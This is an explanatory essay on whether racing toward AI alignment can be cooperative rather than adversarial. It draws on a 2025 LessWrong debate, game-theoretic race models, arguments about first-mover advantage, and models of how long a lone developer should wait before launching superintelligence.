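# Cooperative and adversarial racing in AI development: whether speed toward alignment can be separated from competition

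## Two meanings of racing

Journalists, politicians and researchers often describe the development of artificial intelligence (AI) as a race. Racing can mean trying to reach a goal as fast as possible, or trying to reach it before someone else does. On a running track the two nearly always go together, which is probably why one word has both meanings. The difference has begun to matter in AI because some of the people who most fear hurried, competitive development also think that one part of the work, which they call alignment, should go as fast as possible. It is an open question whether alignment work can move that fast without competition.

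Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend, including when the system is more capable than they are. Most of the difficulty lies in that case, because people can check the work of a weaker system far more easily than the work of one that plans better than they do. The definition does not require the intentions to be good, so an aligned system controlled by a cruel government would do what that government wants.

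Capabilities are what an AI system can do, regardless of how people use it or whether it is aligned. A frontier developer is a company or project that builds the most capable AI systems of its time, such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Several frontier developers say they are working toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. Superintelligence usually means AI that far exceeds people at nearly all such work. Neither term has a precise threshold, but the question of racing doesn't require one.

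### The train and the seat

Racing can mean hurrying to meet a deadline or trying to beat someone else. A passenger running to catch the 8:04 train is racing in the first sense. She loses nothing if a stranger boards ahead of her, and she may hope he holds the door. If the train has only one free seat and two passengers want it, they are racing in the second sense. They run just as hard as she does, but each would be glad if the other fell behind.

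In a cooperative race, participants try to reach a goal as fast as possible and welcome each other's success, as when strangers run to catch the same train. In an adversarial race, they try to reach the goal before others, and another participant's success is a loss, as when passengers run for the same seat. The term "cooperative" is slightly misleading, because the participants don't have to help each other or have agreed on anything.

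Someone racing a deadline and someone racing a rival can run at the same speed, but they would react differently if the rival gave up. A woman running for the 8:04 train would keep running, because the train would still leave on time, while a woman running to get a seat before someone else could slow to a walk. The same test works for AI, at least in principle. A developer's single-developer pace is the speed it would choose if nobody else were building the technology. A developer that hurries only because of its rivals would drop back to that pace if the rivals vanished.

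Much public talk about an AI race is plainly about who will hold the dominant position. *Against racing to AGI*, which argues that such racing is in nobody's interest, cites as an example a passage by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He wrote that superintelligence will bring a decisive economic and military advantage, and asked whether the free world can stay ahead of the authoritarian powers. On this view, a Chinese success is bad news however well the Chinese system behaves.

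### The exchange of autumn 2025

The words "cooperative" and "adversarial" come from an argument on LessWrong, an online forum where people were debating the risks of advanced AI well before today's frontier developers existed. Wei Dai started the argument in autumn 2025 in *Wei Dai's Shortform*, a running thread of brief posts. Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy* describes Dai as a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography and a long-standing contributor to AI safety. Dai listed some habits of thought that he believed the field would be better off without and had taken from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the first organisations to work on these risks. The first item was the plan to race to build a friendly AI (Yudkowsky's older term for something close to aligned AI) before someone builds an unfriendly one.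 Dai added that he had argued against this plan from the beginning, and that Yudkowsky himself was now trying hard to change it.

Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher with funding from MIRI, disagreed strongly. She works on what she calls the learning-theoretic agenda, which tries to describe agents, or things that learn and act toward goals, mathematically. She considered the race to build a friendly AI first absolutely necessary. She wrote that people should also try to ban unfriendly AI, and she saw no contradiction because a plan may contain several parallel efforts, any one of which might succeed.

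Another participant objected that even if a friendly AI does have to come before an unfriendly one, it doesn't follow that building it should be plan A, or that "we" should race to do it. The objector compared this to OpenAI, which, on this account, set out to make sure that AGI would be good for everyone and drifted into wanting to be the one that builds such an AGI. The shift is small and easy to miss, but it turns a wish that someone would solve the problem soon into a competition that "we" could lose.

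Kosoy replied that her position was not at all the same as OpenAI's, and gave three reasons.

1. OpenAI's methods, she wrote, are completely inadequate for solving the alignment problem. She wanted a race to actually solve it, and OpenAI was racing to any sort of superintelligence that wishful thinking says might be okay.
2. By racing she meant "trying to get there as fast as possible", and she did not mean "trying to get there before other people". Her race was cooperative and theirs adversarial.
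3. She had signed the statement on superintelligence from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, and OpenAI had not. The statement, of October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that developers can do it safely, and strong public support.

On plan A, she conceded that parallel efforts compete for people and money, and that a field that spends more on technical research has less for governance. She still wanted both, because each has diminishing returns. But she thought that even a near-best outcome in governance would only provide more time, and that the final solution has to come from technical research.

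### Two rejoinders

The objector granted that Kosoy's own research had not made OpenAI's mistake, and that MIRI had not made all of OpenAI's mistakes. But Dai had been writing about the field's early years, when, the objector said, MIRI was absolutely uncooperative. It kept its research closed and trusted nobody else to build superintelligence, and its plan ended in a "pivotal act", a single decisive use of a powerful AI that would probably strip some governments of their power. The objector also repeated a complaint the researcher Andrew Critch had made as late as 2022, that two copies of MIRI would not have cooperated even with each other.

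People who spent years around MIRI dispute parts of this, especially the idea that it meant to take over the world itself. Who is right about the history hardly matters for the distinction between cooperative and adversarial racing. An organisation could work sincerely on alignment alone and still regard every other group that gets close as a danger, as the objector describes. So a good goal does not by itself make a race cooperative.

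The other rejoinder came from a reader who found it hard to imagine a speed race without competition and proposed climbing as a better metaphor. People can race without competing, as when someone races to catch a train, but the climbing metaphor adds something that neither meaning of "race" includes. The reader pointed out that climbers on Everest must sometimes slow down to avoid altitude sickness, and that a different mountain needs different equipment. The fastest way to reach the top alive therefore includes periods of waiting.

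There is also a better reason for the reader's doubt than the one the reader gave. The slogan Kosoy defended is to build a friendly AI *before someone builds* an unfriendly one. She doesn't need to beat another group that solves alignment, and would presumably be delighted if one did. But she is hurrying because of what other people are building. Without them she would have no deadline, so by the test of the single-developer pace, her race would slow down too. Her race still isn't adversarial in her sense of the word, but competition can set the pace even among developers who wish each other well.

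Dai's objections were never only about rivalry. In the discussion of a longer post on the same plan, *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (Dai, 2025), he argued that nobody can rely on the checking done by a small team that aims for both speed and secrecy. He compared the problem to cryptography, where some algorithms with published security proofs have turned out to be insecure years later, even though the whole field had the chance and the motive to find a flaw. The proofs rested on wrong assumptions about, say, what an attacker can do. Dai considers alignment a harder and less understood problem. One commenter thought the comparison went too far, arguing that although many people overrate the security of systems they make at home, experts can still build one that is probably quite secure if they take enough care and certain mathematical conjectures hold.

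A cooperative race would address half of Dai's complaint. A team that welcomes other people's success has less reason to keep its work secret, and outsiders can then look for the wrong assumption. But the team would still be working in haste. In another post in his shortform thread, Dai said the early field made a clear mistake by neglecting the possibility that nobody can solve alignment in the time available without a long pause in AI development. For some related problems, such as defending people against manipulation by AI, he thinks the pause may have to last for decades. If he is right, even a team with no rivals should try to delay the deadline instead of working faster.

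### Three things in one answer

Kosoy gave her three reasons together in reply to one accusation, and in her view they all separate her from OpenAI, but they concern different matters. One is what the developer is building and whether its methods could produce an aligned system. Another is the developer's attitude toward others who might get there first. The third is whether the developer supports a ban. A developer can meet any one of these tests and fail another. Only her remark about cooperative and adversarial racing answers the question of what racing means.

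A developer's method, its position on a ban, and its attitude toward competitors also call for different kinds of evidence. Whether a method is adequate is a disputed technical judgement. No frontier developer describes its own method as wishful thinking, and an inadequate method may feel much the same as an adequate one to the people using it. A position on a ban is easier to establish because signatures are public, but signing takes little commitment and reveals little about the signer's attitude toward competitors. A company that has fallen behind in an adversarial race has an obvious motive to want everyone stopped. That attitude is the hardest to observe, because it may not show until somebody else is about to succeed.

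Early MIRI, as the objector described it, is one mixed case because its goal was alignment but its stance toward others was hostile. How much the goal matters in such a case is disputed. In the discussion of *What just happened*, a retrospective on the alignment field, its author maintained that MIRI's attempt to solve technical alignment had not made the global situation significantly worse. That may be because a group that tries to solve the theory first, and fails, has built nothing. Dai attributes this to luck. In the comments on *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, he wrote that the ideas for a friendly AI were far from working, and that if they had almost worked, MIRI would have had a high chance of destroying the world. Both may be right. A project that aims at alignment is fairly harmless while it is far from any result, but this is poor evidence of how it would behave when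 close to one.

The same comments contain a second mixed case. One participant had signed the superintelligence statement but thought that, in some circumstances, a group with a working solution should use it despite serious worries about governance and concentrated power. Dai found this surprising because it seemed to contradict the signature. The participant replied, "I think no one should build AGI," but added that if someone is going to build it anyway, it might be correct to build it first, given a way to make it actually aligned. This participant therefore supports a ban but would, under those conditions, try to build AGI before others do. A developer that had signed nothing and had no intention of stopping could sincerely say the same about its competitors.

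Conversely, a firm may be competing hard and expect no ban, yet still have reason to let a rival go ahead. *Discussing how to align transformative AI if it's developed* gives a numerical example. Firm 1 has invested more in safety and has a 10 percent chance of producing an AI that is aligned in a demanding sense, while firm 2 has a 4 percent chance. Firm 1 finishes its alignment work and then tests the result. Under the example's assumptions, the test lowers firm 1's estimate for its own system below 4 percent more than half the time, and firm 1 would then prefer to give firm 2 the opportunity.

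The firm with the better odds can still expect to end up behind, because its possible estimates after the test must average 10 percent but can be spread unevenly around that average. Suppose the test lowers the estimate to 2 percent nine times in ten and raises it to 82 percent the tenth time. The average is then exactly 10 percent (0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 82), but nine times in ten firm 1 does better to let the other go first. Firm 1 then has a cooperative attitude under the definition, even though Kosoy would surely call its methods inadequate, since most of the time neither system is aligned.

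The example holds only if firm 1 cares more about whether the system is aligned than about whose system it is, believes firm 2's figure of 4 percent, and has time to run the test while firm 2 is still working. A developer can choose its own goal and sign a statement whenever it likes, but the other conditions depend partly on what its competitors do and what it thinks of them. This leaves open whether a developer can go as fast as possible toward alignment while others are building the same kind of system, and still be glad if one of them gets there first.

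## Who gains from being first

Developers are likely to welcome each other's success only if they lose little by it, so whether a race is adversarial depends largely on what each gains or loses when another succeeds. If two drug companies are seeking the same patent, each loses if the other succeeds, however their scientists feel about each other, because only one company will hold it. If two doctors want to eliminate the same disease, either one's success gives both what they want, unless they also want the credit.

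### People who race and situations that reward it

*AI as a Trojan horse race* (Katja Grace, 2026) distinguishes people who are racing from a situation whose incentives reward racing. Many people are building AI very fast, but this doesn't show that going fast is the best move for them, even selfishly. Grace imagines chess champions playing aggressively in a place where all the prizes are for checkers. They are playing chess, but any who came to win a prize are making a mistake.

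The difference between racing and having incentives to race matters because people use the race to argue that winning justifies great risks to everyone else, or that talks are pointless because the other side will race regardless. Both arguments hold only if the incentives are those of a race, and the fact that people are racing doesn't establish that. Grace compares the situation to cities hauling wooden horses through their gates, each anxious to get one in before its enemies do, though nobody knows whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers.

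Unlike a Trojan horse, which ruins only the city that lets it in, a misaligned superintelligence could ruin everyone. This makes winning the race less attractive, but it also means that a competitor gains no safety by stopping if its rivals continue. The sensible course then depends on whether the rivals would stop too.

Game theorists call the two possibilities a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. In a stag hunt, each side prefers to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post that takes up Grace's point, calculates when one game becomes the other. If nobody builds superintelligence, both sides get 0. If one side builds it alone, there is a probability p of a disaster in which everyone loses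 D, and otherwise the builder gains W. The builder's expected payoff is (1 − p)W − pD, which is above zero only when p is below W/(W + D).

If disaster is as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 50 percent. If disaster is nine times as bad, the threshold falls to 10 percent, and if it is ninety-nine times as bad, to 1 percent. Above the threshold, neither side wants to build if the other holds back, so an agreement to hold back would not need punishments, only a way for each side to be sure the other is complying. How bad it is to lose the race doesn't affect the threshold, because a side can't lose if its rival is holding back. But if the rival races, racing is still the better response in this set-up.

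In *Against racing to AGI*, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum make a similar case with payoff tables. They start with the payoffs they attribute to supporters of racing: a side gets 4 for racing alone, 3 if neither races, 2 if both race and 0 for holding back alone. They lower the 2 to 1 because of the dangers of a race, and the 4 to 3 because they doubt that the winner could dominate the loser. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. That is true only of strict dominance, because a side that races still never does worse. It gets the same 3 if the other holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the other races. They warn that only the order of the numbers matters, but their order ties racing alone with mutual restraint. For restraint to be stable, racing alone has to be worse than mutual restraint, as it is in the stag hunt.

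*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) gives countries a similarly stark choice, between a complete pause and a race with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. It weighs the winner's advantage against a loss of control that threatens both the developer and its rival, and argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium. However, in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that once the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. Presumably each firm expects another to achieve it anyway.

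Grace's two categories can also blur over time, because people who race by mistake can create the incentives they imagined. In a stag hunt, seeing the other side race is itself a reason to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that racing could be a self-fulfilling prophecy, since a country that races convinces its opponent that restraint won't be mutual.

### What enmity does to safety

The payoffs above are based on a fixed risk of disaster, but a team that wants to be first may raise that risk by cutting corners. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this, which later researchers have extended.

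1. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, which falls at random somewhere between 0 and a maximum μ.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. A team's score is c − s, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds its AI first.
4. The winner's AI works safely with probability s. Otherwise there is a disaster. The losers' precautions make no difference.
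5. A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe success at 1 − e.

The letter e stands for enmity, or how much worse a team finds a rival's safe success than its own. At 0 the team doesn't care who succeeds, and at 1 it finds a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster. A firm that would go bankrupt if its competitor succeeded has high enmity in this sense, even if the two staffs are friendly.

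Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by d. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake only by choosing a safety level slightly below s − d, because it has to make up the whole gap by taking more risk. Its own AI would then be safe with a probability of about s − d, so overtaking is worth about s − d to it. If it stays behind, the leader's AI is safe with probability s, which the follower values at (1 − e)s. Overtaking pays when

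s − d > (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > d/e.

The leader can therefore maintain safety of at most d/e, or 1 if d/e is greater than 1. The results for a lead of 0.2 are as follows.

| Enmity e | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster | Follower's payoff if it stays behind | Follower's payoff if it just overtakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% | 0.8 | 0.8 |

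In each row, the follower gains nothing by overtaking, but it would if the leader took any more precautions while still trying to win. Only the value of coming second changes between rows, while the technology and the gap between the teams stay the same. That change alone takes the chance of disaster from 80 percent to zero.

The derivation holds, but more than one safety level can be stable for the leader. Since the teams choose at the same time, a follower that takes even more risk forces the leader to cut its own safety further to stay in front. The follower still loses, so it has no reason to change its choice. At an enmity of 0.5, any safety level between 0.2 and 0.4 can be stable for the leader. Armstrong and colleagues take 0.4 as the outcome, the most hopeful reading.

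Enmity also depends on how firms divide the prize. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a promise by every firm to give away part of any enormous profit from AI. For example, if enmity is 1, the winner must donate half of its prize, and firms value the donations as much as their own winnings, effective enmity falls to 0.5 and the leader's safety rises from 0.2 to 0.4. If they value the donations only half as much, safety rises to 0.3. Distrust can raise enmity, even between teams with the same aim.

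The model doesn't include time. Speed enters only as the safety a team gives up to beat another team, so at an enmity of 0 the leader takes every precaution and nobody has a reason to hurry. The model therefore can't represent Kosoy's cooperative race. It is good evidence that rivalry can make speed dangerous, but it doesn't test whether speed without rivalry would be safe.

### What teams know about each other

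The abstract of *Racing to the Precipice* also claims that danger grows as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. The paper's results are narrower. Danger is lowest when no team knows even its own capability, but whether it is higher when teams know only their own capability or when they know everyone's depends on enmity and on μ, the maximum capability.

The paper's formulas give the chance of disaster for two teams:

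| Enmity e | Maximum capability μ | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Full knowledge of where rivals stand is safer than partial knowledge when a team is far ahead, because the team has less need to rush. It is more dangerous when a rival is close behind, because the team then cuts its precautions.

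These results also depend on the highest score always winning. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to the model, so a higher score only improves a team's chances. They find that public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge, except in races where a small lead nearly guarantees a win. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, also favour openness, because firms in their model find it harder to sustain a safe pace when each can hide its progress for a while. The 2013 paper is therefore a poor general argument for secrecy between developers.

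### Four tests of a developer's motive

An outsider has to infer a developer's enmity toward its rivals from what it does or says it would do. The outsider can ask whether the developer would welcome another's success, speeds up when a rival does, shares useful results, and would slow down if its rivals vanished, but any of these answers can mislead.

Welcoming another's success comes closest to the definition of a cooperative race, but a promise to do so is easy to make. General worries about racing are even weaker evidence of cooperation, because a company can sincerely worry about a race and still want to win it. For example, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's Charter, in which the company expresses concern that late-stage AGI development could become a competitive race without time for adequate precautions.

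Hostility to a rival's success is also ambiguous. Enmity concerns a rival's *safe* success, but a developer may dread a competitor's launch because it thinks the system is dangerous. The test works only for a system that the developer would accept as safe. If it never accepts anyone else's system as safe, we learn nothing from its willingness to welcome a safe one.

A developer that speeds up when a rival does may be acting on what it learned from the rival rather than trying to win. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) describes what happened after OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. OpenAI disclosed little about its methods, but the release proved that the approach could work at scale. Other companies then knew where to put their effort, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, four months later. A laboratory with no interest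 in beating anyone might have changed direction just as quickly.

How a developer responds when a careful competitor speeds up would reveal more about its motives than how it responds to a reckless one. If a careful competitor speeds up, a developer that only wants alignment solved in time can slow down a little, while one that wants to solve it first has to work faster. If a reckless competitor speeds up, both kinds of developer would speed up too, because there is less time to solve alignment before that competitor launches.

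A developer that doesn't react to its rivals isn't necessarily indifferent to them. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models laboratories that compete for a commercial prize and share the risk of a catastrophe. When one laboratory slows down slightly, the others also slow down if the prize is large compared with what each keeps even without winning, and speed up if it is small. With three laboratories, the reaction changes direction when the prize is three times that amount. Gan's main example uses exactly this ratio, so the others don't react to a small change even though they are competing hard.

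Sharing useful results seems to be a better sign, since it gives away a lead. In Gan's model, if every laboratory publishes its capability findings immediately, nobody can get ahead, and they all slow to the pace they would have chosen together. In practice, laboratories usually publish late or leave something out, which preserves part of their advantage. A leader can also share for strategic reasons. *The IAEA Solution* describes a pact in which the leader shares technical discoveries and the laggard agrees in return not to pursue one kind of technology. Such a pact may well reduce risk, but it also removes one of the leader's competitors in that technology.

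Secrecy can look competitive even when a developer is keeping capability results to itself for fear of helping someone careless. Caution is a much less convincing explanation if the developer withholds a finding that would make a rival's system safer without making it stronger.

The heads of two frontier developers have come close to saying what they would do if their rivals vanished. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too, replied, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that he would prefer it, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. If they meant what they said, both are going faster than they would as the only developer.

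If racers would slow down without their rivals, then the rivals set their pace, but this doesn't show whether the race is cooperative or adversarial. Emery-Xu and colleagues quote a remark by Albert Einstein, printed in Newsweek in 1947, that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb had he known that the Germans would fail to build one. He didn't wish the Germans well. Kosoy's race would also slow down without rivals, although it is cooperative.

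A developer that would continue at full speed without rivals doesn't necessarily have good or bad motives. It might want revenue sooner, or cures for patients who can't wait. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, even a monopolist keeps developing until the added risk outweighs the added profit.

Gan tries to estimate how much of the speed comes from competition. In his illustrative calibration, three competing laboratories take 18 months to go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If arriving early brought no advantage in winning the prize, they would take 55 months, and the chance of catastrophe would be 12 percent. Under a common rule, they would take 69 months, and the chance would be 6 percent.

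In Gan's model, racing is riskier than the common rule both because of the contest and because each laboratory counts only its own share of the danger it adds for everyone. Removing the contest first closes about 91 percent of the gap in risk. If laboratories are first made to count all the danger they create, the contest accounts for only about 39 percent. The direction of the result is more believable than its size, because the contest's share depends on this order and because Gan chose the contest's strength so that the model would reproduce the racing speed he had assumed.

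### Whether AI has a first-place prize

People who argue about the prize for coming first are arguing about what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity, or e. If the developer in second place still gets most of the benefits, its enmity is low and it has little reason to cut corners. If the winner takes everything permanently, enmity is close to 1.

Those who expect a decisive lead often speak of a decisive strategic advantage, a term Bostrom used for technological and other advantages large enough to let someone achieve complete world domination. Aschenbrenner's warning about the free world's lead reflects this expectation, as does Vladimir Putin's remark, quoted by Emery-Xu and colleagues, that whoever leads in AI "will be the ruler of the world." Arbel and Tokson cite the US government's AI Action Plan, which describes a race for global dominance. They also cite Pete Hegseth, the secretary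 of defense, who came close to expressing very high enmity when he said that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of imperfect alignment.

None of these remarks explains why a lead would last. The best explanation is that AI could be used to improve AI. In the scenario *AI 2027*, which *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) summarises, the fictional company OpenBrain works obsessively on automating AI research because it believes that whoever does so first will leave every competitor behind. Arithmetic shows why this might be true. If AI capability doubles every year, a rival six months behind is weaker by a factor of about 1.4. If automated research shortens the doubling time to a month, the same six-month gap becomes a factor of 64. The rival will still reach the leader's present level in six months, unless the leader uses its advantage to stop it.

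Scott Alexander's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* argues that being first to a technology usually doesn't change the balance of power between countries. Edison got rich from electricity, and Benz and Ford from cars, but every developed country now has both technologies. Nuclear weapons were an exception because a country either had the bomb or didn't. Stealth bombers are a more typical case, since America's enemies were left with planes that were only slightly worse. Alexander, writing when GPT-5 was still hypothetical, expected AI to be like the bombers, so that a country two years behind would have slightly worse AI. His argument weakens if progress accelerates, because a two-year gap would then mean a larger difference in capability.

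He allows an exception for a sudden takeoff, in which an AI improves itself so quickly that a country six months behind is hopelessly outmatched. But he thinks the winner would probably not control the result, because nobody could correct the AI at one level of capability before it reached a far higher one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make the same point about an intelligence explosion. A decisive advantage requires someone to remain in control of the AI, and very fast progress makes that less likely.

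Arbel and Tokson, both law professors, argue that the AI race has no finish line. In their view, a country could win a lasting military victory only by using its lead to conquer its competitor, destroy its ability to do AI research or threaten it into permanent subordination. They also argue that knowledge leaks too fast for anyone to keep a long lead. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. Anthropic has reported that three Chinese companies used roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to run more than 16 million exchanges with its models and trained their own systems on the answers. In the commercial race, customers can easily switch from one model to another.

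Countries have kept some technological leads for decades. Arbel and Tokson give the examples of stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips. They attribute these leads to industrial capacity, huge investment and manufacturing skill that nobody can copy from a paper, but they think AI advances spread more easily.

Arbel and Tokson's case is less secure for self-improving AI. They expect diminishing returns, partly because models have so far improved only slowly with each increase in scale. That pattern is weak evidence of how fast progress would be once AI systems do the research. The value of a lead also depends on the pace of progress. DeepSeek took four months to catch up, which was a short delay at the pace of 2024, but if capability doubled every month, a four-month lead would mean a factor of 16. Arbel and Tokson concede that the strategic advantages of superintelligence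 could be enormous. They answer that deploying it before anyone can align it would be reckless, but this doesn't show that being first would bring no advantage.

*Against racing to AGI* takes the possibility of a decisive lead more seriously and asks how large it would have to be. A country with AI at level 30 on some scale might overpower one at level 15 but not one at level 29. A competitor close behind can also steal the leader's model, and the paper judged in 2025 that AI companies were far from able to keep out a determined state. If theft failed, a frightened state might sabotage or even bomb a data centre. The paper concedes that none of this is conclusive, since security may improve and better algorithms may let a leader pull away.

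The objections make a permanent victory much less certain, but not impossible. A developer's motive depends on what it expects, so a company that believes in a winner-take-all finish will treat a rival's success as a loss and act much as it would if the prize were real, even if Arbel and Tokson are right. Better evidence might change its mind, which is one reason to keep Grace's distinction.

Alignment is Alexander's other exception. If unaligned AI could destroy humanity once it reaches some level of capability, people who know how to align it should reach that level before people who don't. Even then, he would prefer everyone to cooperate in adopting the solution, and he regards victory by "the good guys" as second best. Whoever finds a way to align AI still has it after sharing it. The finder might lose some credit or business, but would lose far more if someone else launched an unaligned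 system first.

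## Where the deadline comes from

People who would gladly share a way to align AI may still be in a hurry to find it. Kosoy, for example, is hurrying because of what others are building. But a developer with no rivals would also have reasons not to delay, so only the speed beyond what those reasons explain is due to competition.

### Reasons to hurry alone

The most obvious reason for a deadline is that people are dying. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) puts deaths from disease, ageing and other causes at 170,000 a day, and thinks an aligned superintelligence could prevent most of them. He compares developing superintelligence to a risky operation for severe heart disease. The patient may do well to wait for a better surgeon, but may also die waiting. Bostrom objects to the comparison with Russian roulette because someone who declines to play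 roulette is safe.

Bostrom starts with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. The average person has about 40 years left to live. He assumes that success would hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch kills everyone with probability x, the expected remaining life is (1 − x) × 1,400 years, which exceeds 40 years if x is below 97 percent. This limit depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If success added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 percent.

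A developer can also wait while safety work lowers the risk. Bostrom assumes that the risk falls by a fixed fraction each year, and that one person in 40 dies each year in the meantime. The best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r),

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch (0.025), m₁ is the rate afterwards (about 0.0007), and r is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk (about 0.105 if the risk falls by 10 percent a year). For a risk that starts at 50 percent, the formula gives these waits:

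| Yearly fall in risk | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | 50% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.4% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1.0% |

The wait is longest when safety work progresses at a moderate pace. If the work achieves almost nothing, there is no point in waiting for it, and if it is very fast, it is soon finished.

Bostrom's model probably overstates how many people would die in the first few years of a delay. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is less than 1 percent of the people alive, while the model uses 2.5 percent. Most people alive today will die later, when they are old. With fewer early deaths, the best waits would be longer. They also lengthen if people care less about the distant future. If people discount future years of life by 3 percent a year, the wait of 9.4 years becomes about 11.

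Bostrom also counts only people who are already alive, leaving future generations for later work, and this choice matters far more. If a developer cares only about whether humanity survives, the yearly death rate in the formula becomes the yearly chance of extinction from other causes, say 0.1 percent, and success removes that danger completely. If the risk from AI again starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, the best wait is about 38 years, when the risk is just under 1 percent.

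Hardship is another reason to hurry. Bostrom argues that people who are poor, ill or old have less to lose from a risky launch and more to gain, so a policy that gives them extra weight should favour an earlier date. But *The AI Dilemma*, Houlden's 2024 extension of a model by the economist Chad Jones, finds that the case for accepting a high risk weakens if the economy can also grow without advanced AI. Older people don't all agree with Bostrom either. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom says he is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he is 65, and he finds the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom allows for such disagreement, since people differ about how large the risk is.

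### Risk from waiting and risk from each advance

A world without advanced AI still faces nuclear war and engineered pandemics, which AI might help to prevent. Economists who study such dangers distinguish state risk, which comes from the technology a society already has and accumulates as long as the society stays at that level, from transition risk, which comes from developing new technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, work out how the speed of development affects each.

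Suppose present technology carries a 0.2 percent chance of catastrophe each year, and society needs 50 years to reach a safe level of technology. The total risk is about 10 percent. Moving twice as fast cuts the time to 25 years and the risk to about 5 percent. Speed therefore reduces state risk if there is a safer level to reach. If there isn't, a catastrophe eventually happens at any speed.

Transition risk is different because an experiment with a 5 percent chance of disaster this year may have the same chance in ten years. Running a fixed series of such experiments faster doesn't change the total risk, although cancelling some would lower it. But experiments may be more dangerous when many happen at once. Trammell and Aschenbrenner represent this by making the yearly risk proportional to speed raised to a power, ζ. Doubling the speed halves the time and multiplies the yearly risk by 2^ζ.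 The total risk stays the same if ζ is 1, doubles if ζ is 2, and falls by about 30 percent if ζ is 0.5.

Launching the first superintelligence is mostly a transition risk, while nuclear war is a state risk that an aligned superintelligence might end. Even a developer with no competitors has to weigh one risk against the other. Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that faster technological progress usually makes long-term survival more likely, but they consider a case where all technology accelerates in balance and policy responds sensibly to danger.

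They also give an example in which acceleration is disastrous. The yearly risk is the level of technology multiplied by a factor that shrinks over time, regardless of how fast technology advances. Humanity may survive if technology grows slowly, but if it grows fast enough, catastrophe becomes certain. Alignment may resemble this. If understanding it takes years of thought that better AI doesn't shorten, faster progress in capabilities only makes the danger arrive sooner.

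In the abstract of a later version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner write that the least risky growth rate is typically positive and may easily be high. The business newsletter 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) took this to mean that risk "is not eliminated by waiting. It is outrun." But *Strategy* also quotes a passage saying that faster growth raises transition risk when risk rises more than proportionally with the rate of experiments. The safest growth rate can be positive but well below the present one.

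Kosoy's reason for continuing research was that even very good governance only provides more time. This reason is weaker for a lone developer, because the time runs out only if somebody else eventually builds the dangerous system. A lone developer could reasonably worry that cheaper computers will bring rivals later, and try to finish before they appear. But it would then already be responding to competition from rivals that don't exist yet.

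### How fast a lone developer would go

For a single developer, slowing down by another year is worthwhile as long as the reduction in risk outweighs what is lost by waiting.

Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20 percent and each year of safety work removes a tenth of whatever risk remains. The developer considers a year's delay as bad as one extra percentage point of risk. Someone who counts only the deaths of people now alive would arrive at roughly this figure, since a little under 1 percent of them die each year. The first year of work removes 2 points of risk, so it is worth the delay. The seventh year removes 1.06 points, but the eighth would remove only 0.96, so the developer launches after seven years.

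If a rival also has a 10 percent chance each year of launching first, and the developer thinks this would be 5 points worse than launching its own system at the end of that year, the rival makes each year of waiting half a point worse (10 percent of 5).

| | Cost of a year's delay | Years of waiting | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rival | 1 point | 7 | 9.6% |
| One rival | 1.5 points | 3 | 14.6% |

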